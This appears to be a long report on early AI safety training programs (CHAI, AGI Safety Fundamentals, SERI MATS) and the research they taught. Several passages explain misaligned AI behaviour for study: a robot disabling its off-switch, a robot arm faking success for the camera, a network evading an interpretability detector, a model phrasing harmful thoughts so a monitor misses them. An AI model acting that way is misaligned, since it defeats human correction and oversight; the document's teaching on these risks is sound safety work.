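Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best joint behaviour reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see everything about the world. They also proved that a person who acts as if alone does worse than one who takes the robot into account. Suppose a robot is helping a cook who wants to make either soup, from tomatoes and onions, or salad, from tomatoes and lettuce. A cook making salad alone may as well pick up the tomatoes first. If the robot is watching, the cook does better to start with the lettuce, because then the robot can fetch the tomatoes without having to guess.

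Researchers at CHAI tested something similar in simulation in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They kept the number of ingredients at three, varied the number of recipes, and found that a pair playing the cooperative game earned more reward than a pair using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. They acknowledged that they were still far from aligning machines with people's values in the real world, where a robot faces far more possibilities than in the simulation.

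### The off-switch game

The best-known result from this work concerns whether a robot would let someone turn it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows how uncertainty about the goal can remove that reason.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. It has three options. If it acts without asking, the average result is

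0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

If it switches itself off, the result is 0. Or it can propose the action and leave the switch working. A person who knows which case is real will allow the good action and press the switch to stop the bad one, so the average is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best, and the robot needs no special rule about obeying people. If *U* is the action's value, deferring to a perfectly informed and rational person yields the average of whichever is larger, *U* or 0. That can never be lower than 0 or the average of *U* alone.

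People make mistakes, however. Suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is now worth 6 − 14ε, which is still better than switching off as long as ε is below 3/7, or about 43%. The margin shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
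|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The last row shows the standard model, in which the robot is certain of its objective. Such a robot gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and loses by deferring to anyone who ever makes a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* likewise concludes that a machine that takes its objective for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the person is perfectly rational. The robot therefore has to be uncertain enough to defer, and stay uncertain while it learns.

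### When the model of the person is wrong

All of this assumes that the robot has roughly correct beliefs about the person. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers the case where it doesn't. The first version of an advanced system may well contain errors, and people will want to correct it despite them. The paper therefore changes the model so that the robot's reward function doesn't always match the person's.

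In the earlier example, if a programmer mistakenly leaves the −20 outcome out of the robot's list of possibilities, the robot is in the bottom row of the table. When the person reaches for the switch, the robot can only interpret this as human error, so it has a reason to disable the switch in exactly the situation the switch was for. A smaller mistake can also do harm. The robot might correctly give the action a 90% chance of being good but assume that the person, who never errs, errs a quarter of the time. It would then value deferring at 9 − 11 × 0.25 = 6.25, less than the 7 it expects from acting, so it would act. One time in ten, this would cause a loss of 20 that the person would have prevented.

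This seems to be the most serious objection to the approach, because the guarantee is needed most when somebody has made a mistake in building the system. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in a network linked to MIRI, worked out what the robot will do for any beliefs about the action's value and any pattern of human irrationality. It found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. This result helps predict when a robot will defer, but it doesn't ensure that the robot's beliefs are true.

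A member of CHAI's 2021 cohort later took the problem further in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), which considered the three most common models of how behaviour relates to preferences. One assumes that people always choose what is best for them. Another, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they choose better options more often, with the odds growing exponentially in the difference in value. The third, causal entropy maximisation, assumes that they act as randomly as they can while still earning a given reward. Skalse and Abate noted that real people are much more complicated than these models, and worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each one before a machine draws false conclusions about what the person wants.

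CHAI responded by accepting that its guarantees are conditional and trying to weaken the conditions. Russell claimed only that such machines are provably beneficial "under some conditions", and listed versions of the game in which the robot obeys only partly, or people are unsure of their own preferences or give noisy and incomplete feedback. CHAI had also begun trying assistance games with real people. Russell described this as the first phase of the work, with many problems still open.

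This is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Each extension replaces one model of the person with a more realistic one, which can also be wrong. But a machine with a fixed objective has an extreme form of the same problem, since it gives every other objective a probability of zero. Engineers can at least use the conditional proofs to see which assumptions they have to check.

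### What the interns worked on

Few interns spent their time on assistance games. CHAI's *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020) lists a mentor and a topic for each of that cohort's eight members, and none of the descriptions mentions assistance games. Four projects were fairly close to the subject. Two concerned imitation learning, in which a machine copies demonstrations, and a third was about making learned rewards easier to interpret. In the fourth, Harry Giles studied when Boltzmann rationality is a justified model of people, which bears directly on the objection above. The other four covered dividing neural networks into modules, learning among several agents (two projects), and defending game-playing agents against opponents trained to exploit them.

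The 2021 projects also varied. Neel Nanda studied the internal structure of neural networks, and Yulong Lin worked on making models robust to deliberately misleading inputs. Langosco studied how a trained system can competently pursue the wrong objective, the same failure that a team at AI Safety Camp demonstrated. Joe Benton's project was closer to CHAI's central idea because it involved agents that ask for more information when they need it.

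The mentors' research interests explain much of this pattern. Gleave, whose research was on specifying rewards, worked with six of the sixteen people in the 2021 cohort. Five of the six studied how machines learn or represent rewards, and the sixth worked on defences against adversarial opponents, another of Gleave's interests. An applicant might have been drawn to CHAI by Russell's three principles and then, as in most university labs, spent the summer on whatever a doctoral student needed help with.

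Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) lists three papers that Gleave wrote with members of the 2021 cohort. Skalse and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts co-wrote one on what a machine can learn about rewards from data. If every reward doubles, for example, the best behaviour stays the same, so watching that behaviour can't reveal which set of rewards is the real one. This matters for assistance games, although the paper isn't about them. Jenner co-wrote a paper presenting a software library for imitation learning, and Duan co-wrote one showing that a strategy no human player would fall for could beat superhuman Go programs. By 2023, assistance games were one of five themes in CHAI's research, alongside recommender systems, robustness, cooperation among agents, and social impacts.

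A more recent, undated list of CHAI mentors is just as broad. It covers interpretability, fairness in healthcare and the effects of recommendation algorithms, and only one or two of its ten mentors describe anything like an assistance game. But work on the subject continued. Leon Lang and Andrew Garber, who interned after 2021, both worked on extending CIRL, in Garber's case to situations where the machine can observe more than the person can.

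CHAI's interns also met people with quite different ideas. In the early joint call, applicants could propose work on CIRL with Dylan Hadfield-Menell or on agent foundations with researchers at MIRI. In August 2018, CHAI (2018) reported a weekend workshop, the second of its kind, where five CHAI participants and seven from MIRI discussed the conceptual foundations of AI safety. The MIRI group included Linsefors of AI Safety Camp and Evan Hubinger, later a mentor in SERI MATS. Thirteen people attended, including one with no affiliation, which suggests how small the programs still were.

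Matthew Rahtz, an intern in the 2018 cohort, left CHAI with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable". CHAI chose this testimonial for its website, so it is weak evidence of the typical intern's experience. It is also about research priorities and doesn't show what Rahtz thought about takeoff.

### Why assistance games fit either kind of takeoff

The definition of a CIRL game does not refer to how fast AI improves. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards matter within a game, not how many years separate one generation of AI from the next. The off-switch calculation is also the same whether the robot followed a long series of slightly weaker machines or appeared suddenly. CHAI's stated aim was for people to keep control of AI systems "even as they approach or exceed human-level decision-making capabilities", which covers both gradual and sudden progress.

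People on either side of the argument could therefore see the point of this research. Someone who expects a sudden jump may want a proof in advance, because there would be no time to learn from failures. Someone who expects gradual progress can hope to test assistance games on weaker systems and improve the models of human behaviour along the way. The approach does look safer if progress is gradual, because so much depends on getting those models right, but it doesn't assume that progress will be gradual.

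Some of CHAI's other work may fit the gradual picture a little better. Russell described an analysis of existential risks that included AI systems short of superintelligence, and named interactions among many independent systems as a neglected danger. Such a catastrophe wouldn't require a sudden jump, though it could involve one.

Gleave's career guide comes closer to telling newcomers what to expect, but its advice depends on when transformative AI will arrive. Someone could follow it while expecting either a gradual or a discontinuous takeoff. Gleave reasoned that if transformative AI arrives soon, it will probably resemble current machine learning, and expertise in current methods will be very useful. On this point, the guide linked to Christiano's essay on prosaic alignment. If transformative AI arrives much later, general skill as a researcher matters more. Gleave called the timing contentious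 and left readers to make up their own minds.

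## AGI Safety Fundamentals: open applications and a common reading list

Before 2021, the only regular event in Cambridge for people who wanted to learn about AI safety was a discussion group that met to talk about a paper or blog post. It worked badly because newcomers couldn't follow the conversation and stopped coming, while experienced members had to keep explaining the same ideas. In November 2020 Dewi Erwan, an organiser at Effective Altruism Cambridge, discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, a PhD student at the university, and Ngo offered to compile a structured reading list. Ngo had earlier been a research engineer at DeepMind, and later moved to OpenAI to work on AI governance and forecasting (Filan, 2022, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*).

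They first tried the list on ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world, who met weekly between January and March 2021 in two groups of five. Ngo led one group, and Evan Hubinger, a MIRI participant in the 2018 workshop with CHAI, led the other. Erwan hoped the ten would later lead discussions themselves.

Ngo had no time to write many new texts, so the curriculum mostly used existing ones. The founder of RAISE, an earlier attempt at an AI safety course, later concluded that this was why the Cambridge course had succeeded where RAISE had failed. The drawback was that Ngo could only assign what somebody had already explained well. When a participant from the pilot complained that the new core readings assumed AGI would pursue large-scale goals, Ngo agreed that the question mattered but said a satisfactory text was hard to find. Ngo then found one and swapped it in. Research agendas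 with short, clear introductions probably had a better chance of being included.

Some people in the field doubted that newcomers needed a course, because they had taught themselves from the original papers and posts and thought serious newcomers could do the same. One of the organisers conceded that anyone who managed this might well make a good researcher, but thought it wasted a lot of time. Newcomers were also usually advised to talk to a researcher, which put off people who were afraid of looking foolish. Until then, entering the field had depended in large part on persistence and confidence, and the course made both less necessary.

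### Admission and sorting

Erwan opened the second round to the public in late May 2021 and expected about 50 applications. The organisers have since variously reported receiving 268, 258 and 230. They accepted 168 people, which is 63% of 268 or 65% of 258. Erwan thought lockdowns might partly explain the demand. The organisers had advertised on AI safety mailing lists and through effective altruism groups, so most applicants had probably already heard the basic arguments, as with AI Safety Camp.

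The application form had open questions, such as what the applicant would like to learn about AI safety. Answers ranged from a sentence to long responses, which made applicants' backgrounds hard to compare. Erwan acknowledged that the decisions were inconsistent and that the organisers had probably rejected good candidates just because their answers were short. They also had to turn people away when they ran out of facilitators, the volunteers who led the discussions.

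The organisers then ranked participants and facilitators by estimated knowledge of AI safety, skill in machine learning and career stage. They divided the participants into blocks of fifteen people with adjacent rankings, assigned each block three facilitators of similar rank, and asked everyone when they were free. Thomas Woodside, who also belonged to CHAI's 2021 cohort, wrote a program that found meeting times for three groups of five in each block. Facilitators thought it was important to match people by expertise, but this meant that beginners usually raised their objections with other beginners and had the least chance of hearing an expert disagree with the reading.

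Applications rose to 450 for the next round, in early 2022. BlueDot Impact, the organisation that grew out of the Cambridge group to run the course, made offers to 342 applicants (76%) and spent about £440 per student. It calls this the second round, though the organisers had earlier called it the third because they counted the pilot. Only 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. Two staff members spent two weeks on the applications, and they had so much trouble finding facilitators that they messaged people they knew at the last minute.

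Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* asked only for some fluency in basic statistics and mathematical notation, and offered an optional introductory week for people who knew no machine learning. Unlike CHAI, the course did not test applicants' programming. But *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment*, a call for applicants published after Ngo moved to OpenAI, said the organisers were most enthusiastic about people well placed to do technical alignment research, such as software engineers and students of mathematics, physics, engineering or computer science.

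### Participants and facilitators in 2021

At the end of the summer 2021 round, 83 of the 168 participants (49%) filled in a feedback form. Their median age was 24, and they ranged in age from 16 to 41. Of those who answered the optional questions, 82% were men and 18% were women. The organisers compared the share of women with the 27% in a 2019 survey of effective altruists and the 24% among those accepted to Cambridge's computer science degree. About 70% of respondents were white, 11% were East Asian, 8% were of mixed ethnicity, 4% were South Asian and 1% were Black, and 7% gave another answer.

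The half of participants who didn't respond could change these figures substantially. If all 83 respondents answered the question about gender, about 15 were women. Women would have to make up a little over a third of the nonrespondents for their share of the whole course to reach 27%. That would be surprising, though not impossible if women were more likely to leave early. About 120 participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions, so the form missed at least 37 regular attendees as well as most of those who stopped attending.

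The 28 facilitators came from around the world, and few were senior. The organisers roughly classed eleven as having the machine learning knowledge of a computer science undergraduate and thirteen as having machine learning skills without a PhD. Three had a PhD in the subject and one was a professional. All had read about AI safety before the course began, but the fifteen who returned a form had read, on average, 68% of the core readings and 38% of the optional ones. Participants still rated the facilitators 8.4 out of 10, the highest score for any part of the course itself.

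These facilitators couldn't have taught the material without the reading list. They were fairly inexperienced and guided participants through texts that Ngo had chosen, so the choice of texts mattered more than it did at AI Safety Camp, where participants learned mostly from one another, or at CHAI, where they learned from a mentor who was doing the research.

### What everyone was asked to read

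Each week for seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and then met for an hour and a half. The first half of the course covered reasons to worry about AGI, including threat models and takeoff, and the second half covered possible solutions. Governance groups used a separate reading list for the last three weeks. Participants could then spend about ten hours on a project of their own.

Everyone following the main syllabus was asked to read the core readings, while "further readings" were optional. An agenda counts here as standard if it had core readings. This rule is crude, but whether a text was optional made a big difference in practice. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, found that in a later version of the course, any given optional text rarely had more than 20 readers. One participant in 2021 read every core text and 90% of the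 optional ones, and spent 85 hours on the course, compared with an average of 4.8 hours a week, or about 34 hours over the seven weeks.

The core readings are what Ngo assigned, which may differ from what participants read. BlueDot Impact admits that in 2022 it did not know whether participants were doing the reading, and often did not know who had attended a session.

### Reward modelling

The weeks on solutions began with ways for machines to learn from people. The simplest is to have the machine copy human demonstrations. Ngo points out in his notes that imitation gives a machine the fewest reasons to misbehave, but that it is hard to surpass human ability this way.

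Reward modelling can go further, because people often recognise good work that they couldn't produce. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, for instance, but most people can read two summaries and choose the better one. The method, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works like this:

1. The AI produces two answers to the same request.
2. A person chooses the better one.
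3. After many such choices, engineers train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to answers that people prefer.
4. They then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.
5. People compare some of the new answers, and the engineers update the reward model.

The reward model saves human labour. If an AI needs a million practice attempts and a person takes ten seconds to judge each one, the judging would take about 2,800 hours. The reward model can learn from far fewer comparisons and then score the remaining attempts.

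A standard formula connects scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ)).

Suppose the model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. It predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose A. If the person chooses B, training moves the scores, perhaps to 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B, which raises the predicted probability of B from 27% to 55%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both would not change the prediction.

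The weakness is in the fourth step, where the AI learns to get high scores. A bad answer can score well if the reward model, or the human feedback behind it, is wrong. Reynolds, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to grab a ball but learned to put itself between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to have succeeded. Ngo also set an exercise that asked participants to explain why, in a study of machine-written summaries, pushing the reward model's score ever higher eventually made the summaries worse.

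Neither example requires the machine to intend to deceive anyone. Ngo described the robot's behaviour as deception in an earlier version of his notes, but rewrote the passage after a reader complained that the word was ambiguous. In the later notes, he says that agents of the time were probably not capable of deliberate deception, and presents such cases as simpler behaviour with a similar effect.

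### Iterated amplification

Reward modelling also fails when nobody can tell which answer is better. A person can quickly compare two summaries of a news story, but comparing two summaries of a novel requires reading the novel. The next week therefore covered ways of breaking a hard task into parts that people can judge.

One of the core readings described a model that summarised whole books by summarising short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People could check a step by reading only the text that went into it.

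Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed, applies the idea repeatedly. In the amplification step, a person works on a question with the help of several copies of an AI, each of which answers a smaller question. Together they do better than the AI alone. In the distillation step, engineers train a new AI to give the team's answer on its own. The new AI becomes the assistant in the next round.

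In an invented example, the person can add only two numbers at a time. In the first round, the AI learns from the person to add pairs. In the second, the person receives four numbers, gives each pair to a copy of the AI, and adds the two results. A new AI learns from this to add four numbers at once. The third round produces an AI that can add eight. After ten rounds, the AI can add 1,024 numbers, although the person has never added more than two at a time.

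The hope is that the final AI does what the person would have done with a great deal more time, because every step came from the person's own judgement. But small errors can accumulate. Suppose each new AI makes a fresh mistake on 0.1% of questions, and that mistakes are independent and never cancel out. The AI from round *n* is right only if it makes no fresh mistake and both halves were right, so its probability of being right is

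*c*ₙ = 0.999 × (*c*ₙ₋₁)².

Starting from *c*₀ = 1, ten rounds give 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. A careful person could ask several copies the same question and compare their answers. This would help unless the copies all made the same mistake because they had the same training.

Another difficulty is that some work may not divide up at all. Ngo asked participants to think of a task where a team outperforms the best individual by much less than it does in running a factory. Research mathematics might be an example, since a proof can depend on one person seeing how all the parts fit together. Ngo also asked why even a perfect version of the process might fail to do what people want.

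### Debate

In debate, two AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a person picks the winner, which training then rewards. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one when the debaters were equally able.

In the earlier example of a list of 1,024 numbers, suppose the true total is 5,120 but one debater claims it is 5,130. The judge can't add so many numbers, so the honest debater asks the other for the totals of the two halves. These have to add up to 5,130, so at least one of them is wrong, and the honest debater points to it. They split that half again, and after ten splits the judge has checked ten short claims and only has to look up the single number they still disagree about.

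This only works because any false statement loses the debate. Ngo called this a demanding standard and contrasted it with debates between people, who concentrate on their most important points. Participants spent part of the week's session playing a version of the game that OpenAI had put online. The instructions were to take turns and keep statements short, since otherwise the honest player won too easily.

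The honest debater in the example always knows which half is wrong, but in experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Christiano found that this can fail. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains an error no one can locate. If one step in a hundred is false and the opponent has to guess which, the opponent will usually attack a sound step and lose credibility. The judge can't just reject every long argument, because many true conclusions need one. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Their account of it was a core reading by late 2022, so participants studied the method and a serious objection to it in the same week.

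Ngo acknowledged that amplification and debate had less experimental support than reward modelling, but said there were better reasons to expect them to still work on very capable AI. No technique, he added, had both advantages. In the 2021 survey, participants often said they were still confused about amplification and debate, and about the difference between giving a machine the right objective and getting it to adopt that objective.

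### Interpretability

All these methods judge an AI by what it produces, whereas interpretability research studies what happens inside it. A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the results, and passes on a number if the total is high enough. There may be millions of weights, so an engineer can read every one and still have no idea what the network is doing.

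A researcher might start by finding out what a single neuron responds to. In a network that recognises pictures, a program can gradually change random noise to make the neuron respond more strongly. If the result is full of wheels, the neuron probably detects wheels. The researcher can then follow the weights to see how neurons combine. Suppose a neuron adds 2 for a wheel in the lower part of the picture and 2 for a window in the upper part, subtracts 3, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. A wheel or a window alone gives −1, so the output is 0, but the two together give 1. The neuron is a simple car detector, and the researcher has learned this from the weights, without relying on how the network behaves. Chris Olah and colleagues, whose work was a core reading in both years, call such a group of connected neurons a circuit.

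Another core reading showed how to change a fact stored in a language model by editing the model's weights. A different one described a search for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that had learned the game by playing against itself.

If such methods worked well enough, people could supervise a machine's reasoning as well as its answers. Ngo asked participants to consider what would happen if engineers trained a network using a detector for an unwanted kind of thinking. The network might stop thinking that way, or the same thinking might continue but be spread so widely across its neurons that the detector no longer worked.

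### How the syllabus changed in a year

The table adds up the reading times that Ngo listed beside the core readings for weeks 4 to 7, which covered solutions, governance and careers. Each text counts toward only one agenda. The table gives a range where participants could choose between texts and leaves out readings without a stated time.

| Agenda | Late 2021 (minutes) | Late 2022 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
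| Imitation learning | 20 | 20 |
| Reward modelling and related uses of feedback | 40 | 40, plus one full paper |
| Inferring people's goals from their behaviour | Core, but no time stated | 10 |
| Task decomposition and amplification | 105 | 60 |
| Debate | 15 | 50 |
| Interpretability | 60 | 95 |
| Agent foundations | 55 | 25–30 |
| Governance | 125 | 50 |
| Careers | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 420 | 380–385 |

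Minutes are an imperfect measure. Amplification seems to have lost 45 minutes, but 40 of those were lost because Ngo replaced a paper on summarising books with a five-minute blog post about the same research. Debate gained time partly because of the opposite switch, from a blog post to a paper. The total for the two topics barely changed, going from 120 minutes to 110.

Interpretability's share of the curriculum grew most clearly. In late 2021 it shared week 6, "Other paradigms for safety work", with MIRI's research, and a year later it took up the whole week.

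MIRI's work lost more space in the curriculum than any other technical agenda. It had taken up 55 of the 115 minutes of core material in week 6, with one text explaining MIRI's approach and another on the problems that arise when a reasoner is part of the world it reasons about. By late 2022, agent foundations shared week 7 with governance and careers. Participants read a shorter introduction and then one of three brief articles, only two of which were by MIRI researchers. Excluding governance and careers, agent foundations fell from about 19% of the stated minutes to between 8% and 10%. Ngo writes in his notes that this research has less to do with existing systems than the other approaches do, and that people disagree about its relevance to AI built with neural networks.

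Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original assistance game from CHAI, also moved from core reading in late 2021 to optional reading in late 2022. The 10 minutes that remained in that row of the table went to an essay by Christiano arguing that it would be very hard to infer what people want from what they do, even with unlimited data about their behaviour. Ngo thought CHAI's approach could in principle handle tasks that people can't evaluate, but that the case for it relied on "implausibly accurate models" of human irrationality. CHAI's own researchers had been working on this objection. Participants who read only the core texts in late 2022 would have read the objection but not CHAI's proposal.

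*Technical AI Safety Reading List*, another group's early adaptation of the course, required a summary of assistance games and MIRI's text on embedded agents, and made Christiano's essay defending prosaic alignment optional. The group may have changed Ngo's choices, so the list is only a hint about the original course. It still illustrates how a course can make an assumption seem normal. Participants had to study several methods that make sense only if advanced AI resembles today's machine learning, but they could skip the essay arguing that this was a reasonable bet.

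In a discussion question in the late 2022 syllabus, Ngo asked whether it was reasonable to frame most of the readings in terms of deep learning (the use of large neural networks), and how far a change of methods would undermine those readings. How much this helped must have depended on the group and its facilitator.

Feedback from participants may have contributed to the change. After the summer 2021 round, a few described the readings as very "philosophical" or abstract and suggested including more current problems in machine learning. By late 2022 the core readings included experiments on training language models to follow instructions, having them criticise answers, and using one model to find another's failures. Ngo doesn't seem to have explained the revision. Another obvious reason for it is that language models had improved quickly and researchers had published many more experiments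 that a course could assign. The complaint also came from a small minority, and participants rated the readings 7.5 out of 10 on average.

The late 2022 syllabus may have reached few people through the main course, because the next round began in February 2023 with another version. Most people who read the 2022 version were probably in local groups or studying alone. It is therefore better evidence of what Ngo then considered standard than of what any cohort learned.

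### After 2022

Reynolds, who took the course in 2021 and later led groups in it, listed the readings for early 2023. Week 7 covered governance by default, with about 100 minutes on agent foundations and related topics as an alternative. Reynolds preferred governance, but the group chose agent foundations. The new syllabus changed what a survey of participants could show, because only groups that asked to study MIRI's ideas did so in any depth, whereas the late 2021 syllabus had assigned them to everyone outside the governance groups.

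Later versions dropped agent foundations even as an alternative. BlueDot Impact's later Alignment course includes units on human feedback, scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people can't easily check), robustness, interpretability and technical governance, but none on agent foundations. One AI safety organiser, who was thinking of starting a separate course on conceptual research, still called the removal reasonable. The organiser argued that slow theoretical work was less urgent if powerful AI was coming soon, and that an introductory course shouldn't leave much of the group wondering why they had to learn something.

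Amplification and debate stayed in the curriculum longer. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* kept the main papers on both as core readings, alongside one on "weak-to-strong generalization", in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and test whether it can outperform the weaker one. The newer Technical AI Safety course gives amplification and debate much less room. In its part on further safety techniques, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* assigns 25 minutes of reading across three texts, one of which is a general overview of how to scale human feedback.

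The audience and the teaching changed too. Jones reported that in 2024 some participants in less technical groups found the interpretability readings difficult, but many people enjoyed that session and the one on scalable oversight for their technical depth. In the end-of-course survey, 6% of respondents asked for more technical content. This was nearly the opposite of the 2021 complaint about philosophy, though a small minority made each complaint. Attendance also improved, with 74% of participants coming to the last session before the projects, compared with an estimated 44% in 2023.

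BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is now a free 30-hour course, taken over six days or six weeks. It is for researchers, engineers and promising people early in their careers, and an AI safety expert leads each discussion. BlueDot Impact says its courses together have trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. Its topics include evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its developers. Neither had its own week in Ngo's syllabus. Tennant took the course as a software engineer with some prior reading and, in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, credits the interpretability unit with changing what they work on.

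Local groups also kept adapting the course. In October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism was directing organisers to Ngo's list and to a version that groups could read together during a two-hour meeting. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) covers much of the original material in eight weeks but assigns no work outside the meetings. In the fifth week, students compare debate, task decomposition and weak-to-strong generalization before turning to control methods, such as having a weaker but trusted model check the work of a stronger one. The group wants students to be able to explain why assuming from the start that the model is scheming makes safety claims easier to evaluate.

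## SERI MATS: letting mentors choose

People who finished AGI Safety Fundamentals knew roughly what researchers were working on, but most still had no supervisor. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started the ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS) program to help such people move from reading groups into research. The organisers left the choice of participants largely to the researchers who would supervise them.

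### A trial with one mentor

The six-week trial in late 2021 had only one mentor, Evan Hubinger, who had led a pilot group for the Cambridge course. The organisers asked the course's facilitators to suggest promising participants rather than taking open applications. They interviewed these people and paid those they selected for ten hours of study a week. This probably favoured participants who spoke up in discussions, since facilitators had little else to judge them by.

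The participants worked through Hubinger's reading list. Each then picked one text from a set Hubinger had chosen, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, and wrote a piece that explained and extended it. The organisers planned to publish 10 to 15 of these pieces in December and invited readers to comment, but Hubinger decided who would go on to two months of research. They would work on one of the problems he had listed, alone or in a team, and the organisers hoped to extend the program for anyone whose research he thought was good.

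The organisers used "alignment theory" to mean reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. One of their examples was Hubinger's work on learned optimisation, which was about how a trained system can come to pursue the wrong goal. This work is theory, but it is also prosaic alignment because it is about trained systems.

### From application to Berkeley

The organisers opened applications for summer 2022 and recruited more mentors. MATS counts 31 fellows, then called scholars, and seven mentors in that cohort. The organisers' call for applicants, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), named six of the mentors and set out these steps:

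1. **Preparation.** The ideal applicant understood the field as well as someone who had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals, had done technical research in a subject such as machine learning, mathematics, physics or neuroscience, and strongly wanted a career in alignment.
2. **Written questions.** Each mentor wrote questions that would be enough to identify people they would be happy to supervise. Applicants could try for several mentors but had to answer each one's questions separately.
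3. **Online study.** For four weeks from 6 June, participants spent about ten hours a week reading about a research agenda and discussing it.
4. **Research sprint.** Each participant then worked with a mentor for two weeks, so that both could find out whether they suited each other.
5. **Berkeley.** If the sprint went well, the participant spent eight weeks doing research in Berkeley, from 25 July to 16 September.

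Participants received $6,000 for the online stages and $16,000 for their time in Berkeley, where MATS also covered their housing and other expenses. The Berkeley stipend was $2,000 a week, well above what CHAI paid its interns a year later.

The first step made AGI Safety Fundamentals a sort of entrance course for MATS, although applicants could learn the same material elsewhere. It gave the fellows a common vocabulary. It also meant someone hoping to study agent foundations with John Wentworth, an independent researcher, had probably prepared with a syllabus that spent far more time on reward modelling, amplification and debate.

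For winter 2022–23 the organisers asked for research experience "ideally at a postgraduate level" and hoped for applicants motivated by longtermism, the view that the long-term future has great moral importance. Fellows now trained online for six weeks, at 10 to 20 hours a week, before spending two months in Berkeley. Mentors chose the fellows' initial research directions and met them for an hour or two each week. Applicants could also propose their own project without a mentor, though the organisers warned that this route would probably be more selective.

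MATS's *Winter 2023* reports 58 fellows and 17 mentors in the winter cohort. Some people attended twice, so adding 31 and 58 would overstate the total. Thomas Larsen, for example, worked with Wentworth in the summer and with Nate Soares of MIRI in the winter, according to MATS.

MATS accepted about a third of its applicants in summer 2022, a much smaller share than the first AI Safety Camp or the Cambridge course had accepted. A year later it accepted 15% (69 of 461).

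### What the mentors asked

One successful applicant for summer 2022 published their answers as *My SERI MATS Application*. They had applied to three mentors, whose questions had little in common.

Alex Gray, of OpenAI, asked applicants to choose a risk from future language models, explain how to demonstrate it in existing ones, and propose a way to measure progress. Another part of the question began, "Explain how you could spend $10,000 generating data that would be useful today". One applicant imagined a tool that translates a model's internal activity into plain language, with a second model checking these descriptions for harmful thoughts. The risk was that the first model might word a harmful thought in a way the second didn't recognise. The applicant proposed collecting many paraphrases of the same sentences, and estimated that $10,000 would pay people to find every equivalent of only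 a few thousand sentences.

Leo Gao, of the open research group EleutherAI, asked about "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond and knows that a thief has taken it, but the thief has tampered with the camera, so the picture still shows the diamond. Engineers want to train the AI to answer questions truthfully. It could learn to report what it knows, or to predict what a person looking at the picture would believe. Both give the same answers whenever people can check, so the training could produce either one.

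Gao wanted applicants to explain why engineers can't solve this by penalising answers that resemble a simulated person's. The applicant replied that a model could simulate many different people. If it were penalised for resembling one, it could learn to imitate a slightly different one, and its answers still wouldn't reflect what it had learned.

Stuart Armstrong, of the company Aligned AI, set a more mathematical problem. Applicants had a set of husky pictures, a set of lion pictures, a large unlabelled collection, and some programs that could distinguish the two animals. They had to define a new program that also did so but used different features of the pictures. Then they had to write a formula that could train a neural network to do this.

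Here is one possible answer. Suppose every husky in the labelled pictures is standing on snow and every lion on grass, and the existing program looks only at the ground. The unlabelled collection has 400 pictures, 100 for each combination of animal and ground. A program that looks at the animal will agree with the existing one on 200 of the 400, no better than chance, whereas another program that looks at the ground will agree on all 400. So the formula could be

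loss = error on labelled pictures + λ × (*a* − 0.5)²,

where *a* is the share of unlabelled pictures on which the two programs agree, and λ sets how much independence matters.

This answer has a loophole. If all the labelled pictures were taken by day and half of each unlabelled group at night, a program could classify the daytime pictures by the ground and reverse that rule for the night ones. It would make no errors on the labelled pictures and agree with the existing program on exactly half of the unlabelled ones. It would therefore count as independent under the formula, even though it ignored the animals. Gao's question has the same problem, because a system can differ from a bad solution without being a good one.

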